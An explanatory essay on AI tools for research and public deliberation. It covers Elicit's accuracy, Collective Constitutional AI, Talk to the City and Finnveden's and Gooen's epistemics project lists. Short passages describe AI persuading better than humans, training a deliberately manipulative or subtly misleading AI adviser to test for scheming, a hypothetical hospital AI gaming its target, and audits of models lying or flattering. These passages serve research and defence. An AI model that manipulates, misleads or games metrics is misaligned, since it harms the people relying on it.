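Independent tests suggest that Elicit is better at reading papers than at finding them. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, by Lau and Golder, compared Elicit's searches with those of four existing reviews. Most of Elicit's results were relevant, and they included some studies that the standard searches had missed, but Elicit missed many studies that the standard searches had found. Systematic reviews are supposed to find all the relevant evidence, so Lau and Golder recommend using Elicit for preliminary searches and to supplement standard ones.

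Elicit's results on data extraction depend on the question. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, it found all the relevant data in 80 of 90 extractions from 30 articles. It was perfect on study design and weakest on the variable specific to each review, where it succeeded in 22 of 30. *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, by Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, reported less favourable results from randomised trials. Elicit matched the human reviewer in 20.7% of cases and extracted more in 29.3%, but about half of its entries agreed only partly or deviated. The two studies define success differently, so the gap between them doesn't measure progress or decline, and neither would justify leaving out the human check.

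Published reviews show researchers using Elicit to extract data and then checking its output. *Barriers and facilitators to initiating and adhering to harm reduction services*, a review about people who inject drugs, used Elicit for data extraction, and one of three reviewers checked every entry. *Effects of Low-Carbohydrate and Ketogenic Diets on Anaerobic Performance in Competitive Athletes* used a paid subscription in autumn 2025, and its reviewers found discrepancies in 3 of 15 studies, affecting about 0.9% of individual fields.

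### How much of the safety argument is left

The outer layer of Elicit still looks like what Stuhlmüller and Byun described. A user can see which papers Elicit selected, correct an entry, and exclude a weak study before it affects the conclusion.

The argument for process supervision mostly fails inside each step. The ketogenic-diet reviewers noted that Elicit relied mostly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that they could not choose which model did which job. Ought's own 2023 experiments already used an OpenAI model, so Elicit was never process-supervised at every level. As the models improve, there is also less reason to split the work finely, and more of the reasoning happens inside a single call. Splitting the work still limits scope, since a model that only fills in a column of doses has little room to pursue anything else, but this does not affect the same model's behaviour in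 other products.

Ought also wanted to direct AI towards neglected work such as long-range forecasting, policy and AI safety research. The published evidence of Elicit's use comes largely from health research. Better health reviews are useful, but they are quite different from helping a government decide how far to trust an AI system. Elicit's founders hoped that a working product would show other developers that process supervision was practical, but there is little sign that it changed how the largest developers train their models.

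Even the outer layer protects only users who look at it. Reviewers preparing a journal article have colleagues and referees who expect them to check the entries. Someone using Elicit to settle a question before a meeting can check the same passages but may well not bother.

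## Collective agency: the Collective Intelligence Project and the AI Objectives Institute

Ought built its tools for one person with a question. But suppose everybody in the town with the bad water has read the right studies and knows that farming caused the contamination. The farmers want to keep farming, the households want clean water, and somebody has to pay for a treatment plant, so the town still needs a way to agree on a plan and carry it out.

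*Collective agency* is a group's ability to form shared goals and act on them. The Collective Intelligence Project's launch white paper, published in early 2023, mostly used the term *collective intelligence*, meaning how people set priorities together and carry them out. It treated markets and democratic states as inventions for this purpose that people can remake. The AI Objectives Institute is more concerned with keeping control of the large systems that already act on people's behalf. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023), written by a group that included people from both organizations, argued that today's most powerful systems are institutions such as governments and firms, and that humanity can keep its agency only if its most powerful systems act to bring about the future people want.

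### Progress, safety and participation

Only the richest technology companies and their partners can afford to build the most advanced AI. According to a profile in TIME, the central question for the Collective Intelligence Project's founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, is how ordinary people can still have a say.

In its white paper, the Collective Intelligence Project claimed that people who argue about governing technologies likely to change society a great deal, such as the internet, birth control and advanced AI, tend to give up one of three goals: progress, safety or participation. Supporters of fast, market-led development give up safety. They let the public take part as customers and investors, but a gene-editing start-up might alter a pathogen without anyone outside the company having agreed to the risk. People who would entrust dangerous technology to a few companies or states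 give up participation. The white paper's example is China's zero-Covid policy, which ended in protests and an abrupt reversal. People who want local control and firm limits on new technology give up progress, including advances such as nuclear power and new medicines.

Siddarth and Huang called this the "transformative technology trilemma" and proposed research into institutions that could serve all three goals. They accepted that some trade-offs would remain, but wanted people to base them on evidence about outcomes and public preferences.

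The scheme is useful for sorting positions, but the white paper supports it with examples and doesn't show that a fourth path exists. Participation can improve safety when the people affected by a system notice harms that its developers missed. It can also take time, and a company that waits two months for an assembly may lose ground to one that doesn't. The public may also want less caution than the experts do.

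The white paper divided the work into two parts. The first, *value elicitation*, means finding out what a group wants and combining its members' conflicting answers. One early pilot applied liquid democracy to content moderation, letting people vote themselves or hand their vote to someone they trust. The second part was designing new institutions, starting with a "CI Corporation", a company that would develop technology while capping investors' returns. Most of what the organisation did next was value elicitation.

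### Alignment assemblies

An alignment assembly brings people together to say how an AI system should behave, or how somebody should govern it, and passes the result to a partner able to use it. The Collective Intelligence Project, in *A Roadmap to Democratic AI* (2024), listed five that began in 2023:

| Start | Partner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March | US State Department's Summit for Democracy | Points on which delegates agreed about governing AI |
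| August | Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs | Public preferences for government policy on generative AI |
| October | OpenAI | A ranked list of the risks that most worried the US public |
| October | Anthropic | A model trained on rules from about 1,000 Americans |
| October | Creative Commons | Six principles on the use of its licensed works in AI training |

Creative Commons, which writes licences for sharing creative work, ran its own assembly with the project's support. For OpenAI, the project surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and then held a round table where members of the public met OpenAI staff. One subject that emerged for continued monitoring was whether society was relying too much on language models.

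Huang wanted to go beyond lists. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes the usual trade-off between nuance and scale in gathering public views. People can explain their reasons in a small group but can do little more than tick a box in a mass vote. Huang hoped AI could analyse richer contributions from many more people, and that developers could then use those people's values directly in training a model. The Anthropic experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, was the project's main attempt to do that.

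### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic trains its assistant Claude partly by Constitutional AI, a method in which the developer writes a list of principles, the constitution, in ordinary language. During training, a grader model picks whichever of two possible responses to a prompt better fits a principle, and Anthropic uses these choices to adjust Claude. *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a 2026 paper comparing AI training with law, argues that the public can understand and debate such a list more easily than the unwritten preferences of paid raters. But Anthropic's staff had chosen the principles.

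Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, reported what happened when the public, rather than its developer, supplied the principles for a language model. They used a survey company to recruit 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. They accepted only people who had read about or discussed generative AI, because participants in earlier trials had been confused and submitted off-topic statements. This probably made the sample better informed than the country as a whole.

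Participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements by other participants. They had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding their own. The team supplied 21 example statements to start with. Participants added 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution couldn't meet, such as asking the AI to report illegal activity. This left 275 statements.

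Polis sorted the participants by voting pattern into two groups, which had 708 and 386 members in the raw data. For each statement, the team estimated the probability that a random member of each group would agree, then multiplied the two probabilities. A statement supported by 90% of each group would score 0.81. One supported by everyone in the larger group and 40% of the smaller one would score only 0.40, even though nearly four-fifths of all participants agreed with it. The team set the cut-off at 0.723 because this gave 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution.

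*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this "a kind of rule by the majority", which is only partly right, since a majority that came almost entirely from one group would fail. But the formula protects only the groups that Polis finds. If 5% of participants objected to a rule for religious reasons and were spread evenly across both groups, their objection would hardly affect the score.

Agreement was high, with a median gap of 75 percentage points between the shares voting "agree" and "disagree" on a statement. Huang and colleagues took this to suggest that public input might transcend partisan divides. Vague wording probably accounts for some of the agreement. Few people will vote against a statement that AI should be respectful, but voters may still disagree about whether a particular joke is respectful. Huang and colleagues list this among the limits of the method.

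The selection rule also removed disagreements instead of resolving them. Anthropic's October 2023 blog post *Collective Constitutional AI* gives examples of excluded statements, including one that asked the AI to put the common good above individual rights and another that asked it to put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both failed because the two groups disagreed about them. The experiment also had no procedure for deciding what the model should do when two accepted principles conflict, which is often when a user most needs to know its values.

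About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility, for example for people with disabilities. Its principles also tended to describe what the AI should do, while Anthropic's focused on what it should avoid.

### What changed in the model

Huang and colleagues trained two small models that were identical except for the constitution. The models scored about the same on general knowledge (72.3% with the public's constitution and 72.4% with Anthropic's) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias on all nine dimensions, including gender, race and disability. Anthropic described the difference in its post as clear but small.

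Raters who talked to both models found them about equally helpful. Anthropic's version scored 22 Elo points higher on harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. The academic paper reports this difference as just statistically significant, while the earlier blog post reports no significant difference.

When the models answered opinion poll questions, the public's model was 2 to 3 percentage points less like Americans of every political persuasion. Huang and colleagues think it declined to give an opinion more often because the public had asked for impartiality. People may want an assistant that doesn't share their politics, so a model can follow the public's wishes while resembling the public less.

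When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. Two of the researchers chose such prompts to bring out differences between the constitutions, so the example shows that the constitution can change a model's answer, but not how often it does in normal use.

No test measured whether either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write constitutions, still described this as an open question. The comparison also used the same training prompts for both models. Anthropic said this was likely a mistake, because some of the public's principles had little to do with the prompts, so the model had few chances to learn them.

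The Collective Intelligence Project wrote in its roadmap that Claude 3, released in March 2024, "was based on the constitution we created". This overstates what happened. According to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, most of Claude's principles had not changed since May 2023, and the public input had led the company to add one, on being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic was replacing the list with a long document explaining what Claude is and which values it should have. Anthropic reasoned that models cope better with new situations if they apply broad principles than if they follow specific rules mechanically. Anthropic wrote the new constitution and treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave. A version of the public's principle may survive in it, but Anthropic replaced the list less than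 two years after adding that principle.

Anthropic still made an unusual concession by adding a principle to a commercial product because of a public vote. Outsiders would also find this step of the experiment the hardest to repeat. Anthropic doubted that the team could have done the training without working closely with the method's developers, so a group without contacts at an AI lab might be able to produce a list of principles but not train a model on them.

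### From asking the public to testing the models

Changing model behaviour was one of six priorities in the Collective Intelligence Project's 2024 roadmap. The others were public input at other points in an AI system's life, closer ties between open-source programmers and people who work on democracy, assemblies in more countries, AI tools for democratic governance, and new ways to own and run AI companies.

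Some of its proposals would have given the public more leverage than a list of principles would. People could help decide whether a system should be released at all, and set red lines that no release may cross. After a serious incident, an evaluation jury could decide on a proportionate response. A permanent council inside an AI company, with members chosen partly by broad sampling, could represent the collective interest.

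The roadmap also urged caution about replacing participants with AI agents that speak for them. Such agents could let millions of people deliberate cheaply, but people may lose some control over what is said on their behalf, and agents could misreport their owners' views at great scale.

By the end of 2024 the Collective Intelligence Project had moved away from the idea behind the Anthropic experiment. Its *2024 Annual Report* describes 2023 as the year it demonstrated its approach and 2024 as the year it adapted and scaled that approach. The web version calls the hope that aligning single models with human values will bring collective benefit a "fantasy" that is "crumbling". The organisation expects a world of many interacting AI agents, where the institutions around the models matter as much as any one model's values. If so, even a perfect public constitution for Claude would leave most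 of the problem unsolved.

Global Dialogues, its main programme since then, repeatedly asks roughly a thousand people from dozens of countries what they expect and fear from AI. This addresses one weakness of the 2023 work, in which a thousand Americans wrote rules for a product used around the world. The project publishes the results and has run a Global Dialogues Challenge to get outsiders to use them. The surveys show how attitudes differ between countries and change over time, but no company has to act on them.

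In 2025 the organisation also launched Weval, a website where people can write tests for AI models on subjects they know. A midwife, for instance, could describe what a safe answer about bleeding in pregnancy must include, and the site would run the question on several models and publish the results. The site can publish a bad score without the developer's permission, so this approach depends less on developers' cooperation. It still depends on developers or their customers caring about the score, and on the test's author being right.

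The organisation is still a non-profit, and its roadmap lists the Ford Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its donors. On its Mozilla Data Collective page, *Collective Intelligence Project*, it describes its work as building "democratic infrastructure" for AI and names concentration of power as one of the risks it wants to reduce. Siddarth stayed to lead the organisation, while Huang joined Anthropic as a researcher.

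### Markets and bureaucracies as flawed optimisers

Peter Eckersley, who started the AI Objectives Institute, came to the subject through machine learning. Most AI systems optimise a single score, and he argued in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that this goes wrong when people have several goals that can't be reduced to one another. He drew on proofs by ethicists that appear to show that no formal rule can satisfy every reasonable requirement at once, and concluded that a very capable AI should not have a single fixed function to maximise.

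The institute's February 2023 white paper applies a similar idea to society, arguing that markets and bureaucracies already optimise for flawed goals and that AI can make this worse or help to repair it. A factory that pollutes a river, for example, is responding to prices that don't include the harm to fish. A hospital required to see every patient within four hours may admit people just before the deadline because the target measures waiting time and not whether patients get better.

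Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, independently described the common mechanism in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022). He wrote that markets, bureaucracies and computers all handle more information than a person can by reducing reality to narrow inputs such as prices, entries on forms and bits, which leaves whatever doesn't fit those inputs out of the decision.

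AI could worsen this by pursuing the same narrow measure faster. If the hospital had an AI system manage its beds and judged it by the four-hour target, the system might find ways to meet the target that no manager had thought of. Language models could also help, because they can read what the form leaves out, such as ten thousand patients' descriptions of their treatment. The institute's tools depend on language models being able to help in this way.

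Economists fairly object to the comparison because nobody gives a market a goal. A market consists of people pursuing their own interests, and bad outcomes often arise because no one can do better by changing course alone. Fishing crews who expect one another to overfish may deplete the fishery even if they understand the problem perfectly. Eckersley conceded early on that the institute had probably overemphasised the idea that markets' objectives are missing something, and said it aimed to reduce failures by both markets and regulators.

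The two accounts often lead to the same remedy. A charge on each ton of fish adds a missing cost to the price and gets everyone out of the trap at once. But somebody has to set the charge, and the crews, their customers and the people downriver will disagree about how high it should be. Better information about what each group wants helps with that decision, whichever account of the failure is right.

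The institute also had a more technical plan. In a roadmap for an "open agency", Turan, Collins and colleagues proposed working toward a very ambitious design for safe AI by building smaller versions first. The full design requires a formal model of much of the world that people could use to check a proposed plan before an AI system carried it out. Institutions would use the smaller versions for decisions in a single field, and their experience would help improve the design. For example, a government might test a flood plan on a model of one river long before anyone had modeled the whole economy.

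### Talk to the City, step by step

Talk to the City, the institute's best-known tool, turns a large pile of written comments into a report that a person can read in a few minutes. Suppose a council asks residents about its buses and gets 5,000 replies. In the original version of the tool, the work went roughly like this:

- Someone puts the replies into a spreadsheet, with one comment in each row.
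- A language model reads each comment and extracts its separate claims. "The night bus never comes and I don't feel safe waiting for it" becomes one claim about reliability and one about safety.
- Another model turns each claim into a list of numbers, so that claims with similar meanings have similar numbers.
- A clustering program groups claims whose numbers are close together.
- A language model reads a sample from each cluster, gives the cluster a name and summarises it.
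- The report shows the claims as dots on a map, coloured by cluster, with the summaries alongside. A reader can open a dot to see the claim.

A later version first has a language model draft topics and subtopics from the comments, then extracts claims under those headings and merges duplicates. This produces tidier reports, but the model's initial list of topics strongly influences what a reader sees.

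In Polis, people vote on each other's statements, so the results show how many agree. Talk to the City needs no votes; it lets people explain themselves in their own words and groups their comments into clusters. The size of a cluster shows how often people raised a point, not how many would support it. Two hundred complaints about cycle lanes may come from the only two hundred people in the city who object to them, or from a campaign that gave its supporters the same paragraph to submit.

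The main safeguard against error is that readers can trace a point in the report to the comment behind it. This lets them catch claims the model made up or distorted, but not claims it failed to extract, because those have no dot to open. For a stronger check, several people could read the same few hundred comments, list the claims without seeing the model's list, and compare the results. They would also need to test whether the summaries fairly represent minority views, since a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the people who disagreed.

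The tool's most visible use was in Japan, where Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer, used Talk to the City to follow what voters were saying during his 2024 campaign for governor of Tokyo. His supporters called this method broad listening. He came fifth with about 150,000 votes. Japanese developers then built a similar tool, Kouchou AI, for local governments and political parties, and Anno won a seat in the upper house of parliament in 2025. His case is good evidence that people outside the institute found the tool worth using, but it provides little evidence about whether the tool improved his policies, because nobody can compare his campaign with the same campaign run without it.

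The institute remains small. Eckersley died in 2022, and Deger Turan, who led it afterwards, left in 2024 to run the forecasting platform Metaculus. According to *Ai Objectives Institute*, a page for donors, it received nonprofit status in 2024. *Aligning what?*, an overview of one part of AI safety research, lists it among several groups and individuals who study markets and cultures as things that need aligning. The overview estimates that the whole field has five to ten full-time workers. The code for Talk to the City is public, so the tool can outlast the institute's work on it, as the Japanese version has shown.

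### Whose reasoning improves

Participants in a Polis assembly learn little. They read and vote on a few dozen short statements, and no one gives them evidence or answers their questions. Huang and colleagues suggested that discussion between participants might produce more considered views. The people who receive the results learn the most, for instance that the public cares more about accessibility than they had assumed. Talk to the City similarly informs the official or candidate who reads the report, while the people who wrote the comments may never see it.

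Both organisations' tools differ from Elicit in who is harmed by mistakes. A researcher who uses Elicit badly mostly harms their own work, and colleagues can check it. If a council misreads a Talk to the City report, the residents bear the consequences, and they may not know that a model left out what they said. The case for letting participants see and correct the summary is therefore stronger than for a private research tool.

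The two organizations also define success differently. The Collective Intelligence Project wanted concrete changes in real processes, and in the Anthropic experiment an observer can look for one such change, a different model. The AI Objectives Institute's standard is harder to test. Its tools succeed if institutions come to pursue what people want, but a city's budget changes for many reasons besides a good report on the buses.

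Neither organisation can make anyone act on what the public says. Anthropic decided which of the public's principles to adopt, and Anno could have ignored every cluster on the map. A ministry that runs an assembly on its own policy, as Taiwan's did, at least has the authority to act on the result, although it too can decide not to.

### Participation without power

Critics say that consulting the public changes little when a company is free to ignore the result. It might also do harm, because the company can cite the exercise as proof that its decisions are democratic. Anthropic chose to run the 2023 experiment, helped choose the participants, supplied the model and kept the right to decide what to use. It used a principle about disability, which probably didn't require it to give up anything important. A public vote telling a company to delay a profitable product would be a harder test.

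The Collective Intelligence Project largely accepts the point. Its roadmap describes public input as necessary but not sufficient, and calls for a democratic AI ecosystem that is good for people, "not just one that asks them questions at regular intervals". It suggests that a cap on profits might do more for people's lives than any amount of consultation. The organisation also recruited Nathan Schneider, a scholar of cooperatives and online governance whose essay *Shared Code* appeared in October 2024. In *Democratizing AI*, Schneider said he had joined to take the organisation's work a step further by bringing democracy into companies themselves. This is a coherent answer, but it would require investors to give up control of some of the most valuable companies in the world, and a non-profit that depends on those companies' cooperation is poorly placed to insist on that.

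Another reply is that nobody will give these methods authority until someone shows that they work. In 2022 a company could say that no one knew how to turn a thousand people's opinions into a trained model, but that has not been true since 2023. A version that binds a company would need a better process, though. The project moderated the statements by itself, based the cut-off on the length of Anthropic's own list, and excluded people who hadn't heard of generative AI. These shortcuts are sensible in an experiment, but each would give people a reason to challenge a binding result.

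In *Toward Democracy Levels for AI*, Ovadya et al. (2024) propose a framework for rating how democratically decisions in a given area are actually made. They intend it to provide milestones and to help hold AI organisations to account. A company that claims to have consulted the public would have to say whether the public advised it, chose between options or had the final word.

The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published a deeper objection, that projects like Collective Constitutional AI treat democratic values as fixed quantities to be collected and written into a machine. In a democracy, people change their minds through argument, and those who lose a vote can try again at the next one. A constitution that a model learned from one survey in 2023 gives people no later chance to change it. Repeated surveys such as Global Dialogues partly address this, but only if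 changed answers lead to a changed model.

The public's power to insist may also weaken over time. Governments listen to their citizens partly because they need their work and taxes. If AI companies came to supply most of a state's revenue, the state would have less reason to care whether an assembly of its citizens was satisfied. This is a reason to win binding rights for the public early, while companies and governments still need its cooperation. It also makes how slowly both agendas move the public from advising to having authority look like their most serious weakness.

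## Lukas Finnveden's project lists and other lists by individual researchers

In *Project ideas*, his January 2024 list on epistemics, Finnveden asks how to make AI systems' answers good and how people could tell which ones to believe. Suppose a town's residents favour a particular treatment plant. The town still has to find out whether the plant would work, and its officials will probably soon ask an AI system, as will everyone hoping to influence them. Finnveden wrote the list for readers looking for a project, and credits the researcher Carl Shulman with many of the ideas.

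### How AI could help or harm what people believe

Finnveden thinks AI could settle many questions that are now too expensive to study properly. People tend to agree once the evidence is overwhelming, and cheap AI labour could produce that much evidence on far more subjects. Developers might also come to know more about an AI system's motives than anyone knows about a human expert's, though he says this may take significant progress in controlling what motives AI systems have. Researchers can also control what text a model is trained on. Unlike an economist who remembers the 2008 crash, a model trained only on earlier text could be asked to predict it, and developers could see which ways of reasoning bring it closest to the right answer.

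Finnveden's first worry is persuasion. An AI system that talks to people all over the world could learn from more conversations than any salesman has ever had, and he expected such systems to become much better than humans at changing minds. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) has since reported that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

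People may want AI assistants to shield them from such attempts, which also worries Finnveden. Someone could tell their assistant to keep out arguments for a view they find repugnant, and if the view is correct, they may never find out. A community could press all its members to do the same. He also suspects that groups have had to keep their beliefs roughly accurate to gain and hold influence. If AI systems made every decision, a group could believe almost anything without losing power. He doesn't know how much this pressure mattered in the past, and notes in a footnote that religions have spread widely despite many false beliefs.

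He therefore thinks early choices could have lasting effects. Trust takes years to earn, so an institution that starts now will have a track record when people need it. He also sees a chance, which may not last, to get opposing parties to agree on a method before they know which side AI-based analysis will support. For example, two parties who disagree about whether a minimum wage destroys jobs might both agree now to take a particular method seriously, because each expects to be proved right. Once the method's results favor one party, the other has a reason to call it unreliable. A party that had already agreed to the method could still back out, but it would have to explain why it had praised the method a year earlier.

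### The January projects

Finnveden's technical projects would make AI better at forecasting, philosophy and spotting dishonest arguments. He would rather draw out abilities that models already have than give them new ones, because a hostile AI could use abilities that its developers didn't know about. In a method from the researcher Tom Davidson, experimenters would train an AI to manipulate people, then find the arguments that work equally well for true and false conclusions and teach other systems to flag them. Finnveden hopes that lessons from questions with known answers would carry over to subjects without them, such as ethics.

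He also lists tools for individuals. One would argue for an opposing ideology so well that the ideology's supporters couldn't tell the AI from one of their own. Another would search a user's opinions for contradictions. Finnveden relays Fin Moorhouse's warning that a person who firmly believes one conspiracy theory may need to adopt several more to make their views consistent. A tool that only removes contradictions could therefore make its user's beliefs worse. Finnveden wants experiments on whether such tools help people answer difficult questions.

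Other projects would help people trust AI exactly as much as it deserves. A model could give a justification that readers can check step by step, so its motives would matter less. A developer could publish how it trained the model, although training data is valuable and there is too much of it to read. Finnveden thinks a short written constitution, like the one Anthropic used, partly solves this problem. A government with its own AI engineers could rerun the important experiments, but most people would have to rely on a track record or on somebody they trust. He suggests asking officials, researchers and voters what would convince them, but warns that people are bad at predicting their own reactions.

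One of Finnveden's two favourite projects is an organisation that uses the best available AI to investigate important questions. He would model it on GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes its reasoning in enough detail for outsiders to check. He also suggests a government version, like the Congressional Budget Office, which gives the US Congress estimates that don't come from the president's staff. In a survey he cites, more than 30 economists agreed that the office had issued credible forecasts about both parties' proposals, and none disagreed.

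The comparison with GiveWell gets weaker as the organisation grows. Critics can read one careful report closely, but if AI lets the staff publish a thousand, outsiders won't check most of them. The organisation would then have to publish how often its own spot checks found mistakes, and readers would have to trust those figures.

His other favourite is legislation against harmful persuasion. Finnveden isn't sure what it should look like, but he has several suggestions. A law could require chatbots paid for by a political campaign to cite a source for every claim and take the same position with every voter. Another could stop companies from paying a chatbot's developer to change what it says. Under the consistency rule, a campaign's chatbot couldn't promise farmers that nothing will change and promise households clean water by spring. The citation rule is weaker, because a chatbot can mislead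 people by choosing which true facts to cite.

A law that lets officials decide what counts as misleading also gives them power over political speech. In his August essay, which Forethought also publishes, Finnveden considers a ban on blatant falsehoods by AI systems. He thinks the ban could be good if judges applied it reasonably and only to extreme cases, but very bad if politicians used it to push an agenda.

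### Which projects would last

That essay, *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, is mostly about how to choose among technical projects. Finnveden thought it was easy to improve AI forecasting for a while, but expected much of that work to stop mattering within a couple of years.

One reason is what AI researchers call the *bitter lesson*: methods that build in human knowledge tend to lose to general methods that use more computing power. Ought's program for finding the placebo in a medical trial also lost out, because later models could read a whole paper at once. Finnveden would rather work on methods that improve as computing power grows. Todd (2024), in *Project idea*, similarly advises people starting organisations to build something that gets better as AI does.

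The other reason is that AI companies have huge incentives to build agents that can carry out long tasks, so a small non-profit working on the same problem would add little. Finnveden also rules out work that is too narrow to matter much, such as a tool that automatically finds and combines randomised medical trials, though many researchers now use Elicit for something similar.

He distinguishes direct projects, which improve AI's reasoning or the rules for using it, from indirect ones, which show people what AI will soon be able to do so that they prepare. An indirect project can succeed even if its methods don't work on later models. For example, a forecasting system that persuaded a minister to hire people who can check AI advice would have succeeded even if nobody used it five years later.

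Finnveden was only somewhat convinced by the indirect approach, because officials may judge AI by how clever a chatbot seems and ignore specialised tests. Human forecasting has never been widely adopted, although he thinks it is useful. He guesses that AI forecasting will be adopted more widely, because developers already measure AI systems with numbers, and systems that clearly beat experts would give institutions a stronger reason to change.

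He likes benchmarks, or standard tests, because they can serve both purposes. Developers may keep trying to beat a good test long after any one method is obsolete, and outsiders can use the scores to see how fast AI is improving. Forecasting has an extra advantage because there are always new questions whose answers no model can have seen. But developers will improve whatever the test measures, so a model could top a benchmark about elections and share prices and still give poor advice on a treaty.

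### Why judgement is hard to train

Finnveden wants AI to improve faster at understanding the world than at building new technology. He uses "understanding" to mean forecasting, policy, geopolitical strategy and philosophy. He suspects this would be safer, but says he isn't confident.

This order is also harder to achieve because policy advice gets no quick feedback to train on, as Ought had also argued. Even ten years after a government makes a deal with China, nobody can see what would have happened without it. Engineers can also use precise mathematical models more often and divide their problems into separate parts, and political bias affects their work less than a strategist's.

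Finnveden's plan for training forecasters depends on how soon the answers arrive:

| Time until the answer | Feedback available | How he would improve the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| About a day | Plenty | Train on large numbers of questions written by AI, and let the model learn rules of thumb it may not be able to explain |
| 1 to 12 months | Some | Have models follow different reasoning strategies, then teach the ones that work |
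| More than a year | None in time to train on | Use human feedback, guided by what worked on the medium-range questions |

A team working on daily questions could get 365 rounds of answers in a year, while a team working on six-month questions would get two. Long-range forecasters therefore have to rely on lessons from short-range questions, and people need to understand those lessons to judge whether they still apply. "Arguments from analogy usually fail" might still be useful advice about the next decade. A 100,000-word prompt that improves the score for reasons nobody understands might not work on long-range questions, and nobody could tell in advance.

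He also proposes an adversarial test on medium-range questions. One team would make an AI adviser as subtly misleading as it could, and another group would use the adviser without knowing this. If the second group made terrible forecasts, Finnveden thinks everyone should assume that a scheming AI could mislead people about longer-range questions too.

### One project against the tests

One of Finnveden's proposals is to automate the writing and scoring of forecasting questions. An AI system reads the morning's news and writes a question, such as whether the town council will approve money for the treatment plant by the end of next month. Another system gives a probability. When the date arrives, a third finds out what happened and scores the forecast. It could use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower scores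 are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the council approves the money and 0.49 if it doesn't.

The project fits the bitter lesson because a developer with ten times the computing power could produce and score roughly ten times as many questions, without anyone having to write down what good forecasters know. It also works as an indirect project, because a public record of scored forecasts is easy to show to a minister.

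It is less clear that outsiders need to do it. Finnveden thought all his ideas did well on his criteria, but *AI for AI for Epistemics*, a later Forethought article about what changes as AI takes over more research, says there is probably already interest in investing in forecasting. An independent team might still be useful if it wrote questions that no trader would pay for, such as whether a new safety rule will reduce accidents.

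Finnveden's main worry in 2024 was that models weren't yet good enough to make the project easy. That is probably less of a problem now, since Forethought says model quality was the central obstacle to such tools two years earlier but is much less of one today.

The weak point seems to be the AI that does the marking. If it gets 5% of yes-or-no questions wrong at random, a forecaster trained on its marks earns the best average score by giving a 95% probability to events that are certain. Developers can correct for that if they know the error rate. Biased errors are worse, because a marker that treats every government press release as true would train the forecaster to do the same.

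Waiting for answers also slows a team down, so Finnveden suggests *past-casting*, which means testing a model on events that happened after its training data ends. The model should be able to read news from before the event, but an article dated March may contain an update from June. Danny Halawi and colleagues avoided this by limiting their system to a few websites with reliable dates, which cut it off from most of the web.

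A more ambitious method would be to train a model on all its text in order of date, so that each saved version has seen nothing written after a certain point. Developers won't risk this on an expensive model until smaller trials show that it does no harm, and they can't switch to it halfway through training, so Finnveden wanted somebody to run the trials early.

### Gooen's outlines and the hackathon list

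Ozzie Gooen, who runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, wrote nine short outlines, mostly about measurement and incentives. One describes a way to test AI forecasters without waiting for the events they forecast. If a system gives a law a 60% chance of passing by June and a 50% chance of passing by December, a tester can see immediately that at least one number is wrong. The test can catch bad forecasters, but passing it doesn't show that a forecaster is good, because consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

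Gooen also outlined question-marking agents that would follow instructions about which AI model to use and keep records so that others could audit the results. In another outline, government or independent researchers would get access to AI companies' private logs to find out how often models lied or encouraged users to trust them too much. Checking whether a chatbot follows Finnveden's rule of taking the same position with everyone would require similar evidence, because each voter sees only one conversation. Gooen thought his ideas were too technical and speculative to get much attention on the forums where he posts.

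*Hackathon categories*, an outline for a 2025 event where people built prototypes, is much more practical. Its projects are small enough to attempt immediately, and many come with steps to follow. For *Honest Friend*, a builder would find prompts that make a model criticize a piece of writing as harshly as it can, then pass the criticisms to a second prompt that explains them sympathetically and suggests improvements. The risk is that a model told to find devastating faults will find them in good writing too. In one suggested variation, the models first discuss how serious each criticism is.

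In *Crux Finder*, an AI questions two people separately about something they disagree on, then writes a summary that suggests what might be driving the disagreement. Each person responds to the summary, and the AI revises it over several rounds. The builders would check whether the summary stops changing after two or three rounds. A stable summary could mean that the AI has found the real disagreement, or just that both people are tired of correcting it, so the builders would also need to ask whether the two people understand each other better afterwards.

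The outline also has a scale for measuring falsehood in *microlies*, on which a blatant falsehood counts as one lie and a slight exaggeration as a small fraction of one. An AI would learn from human examples how to score statements, then use the scale to compare publicly available models. The list gives two drawbacks of a similar project, a website that scores how much models flatter their users. The website may just repeat existing research, and somebody would have to decide how much each type of flattery counts. The outline also includes AI-written community notes for any sentence on any website, an idea that Forethought later developed into its context notes.

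### Prizes for wisdom and philosophy

In 2024 Owen Cotton-Barratt and the research group AI Impacts ran an essay contest on automating wisdom and philosophy, a subject that Finnveden's list only touches on. Cotton-Barratt defined wisdom roughly as thinking that is good at avoiding large mistakes. For example, a plan can defeat its original purpose even if each step is clever and follows from the last. He defined philosophy as trying to find answers by thinking when nobody can observe them. One suggested topic was whether researchers could learn which methods work by testing models on philosophical questions whose answers they held back.

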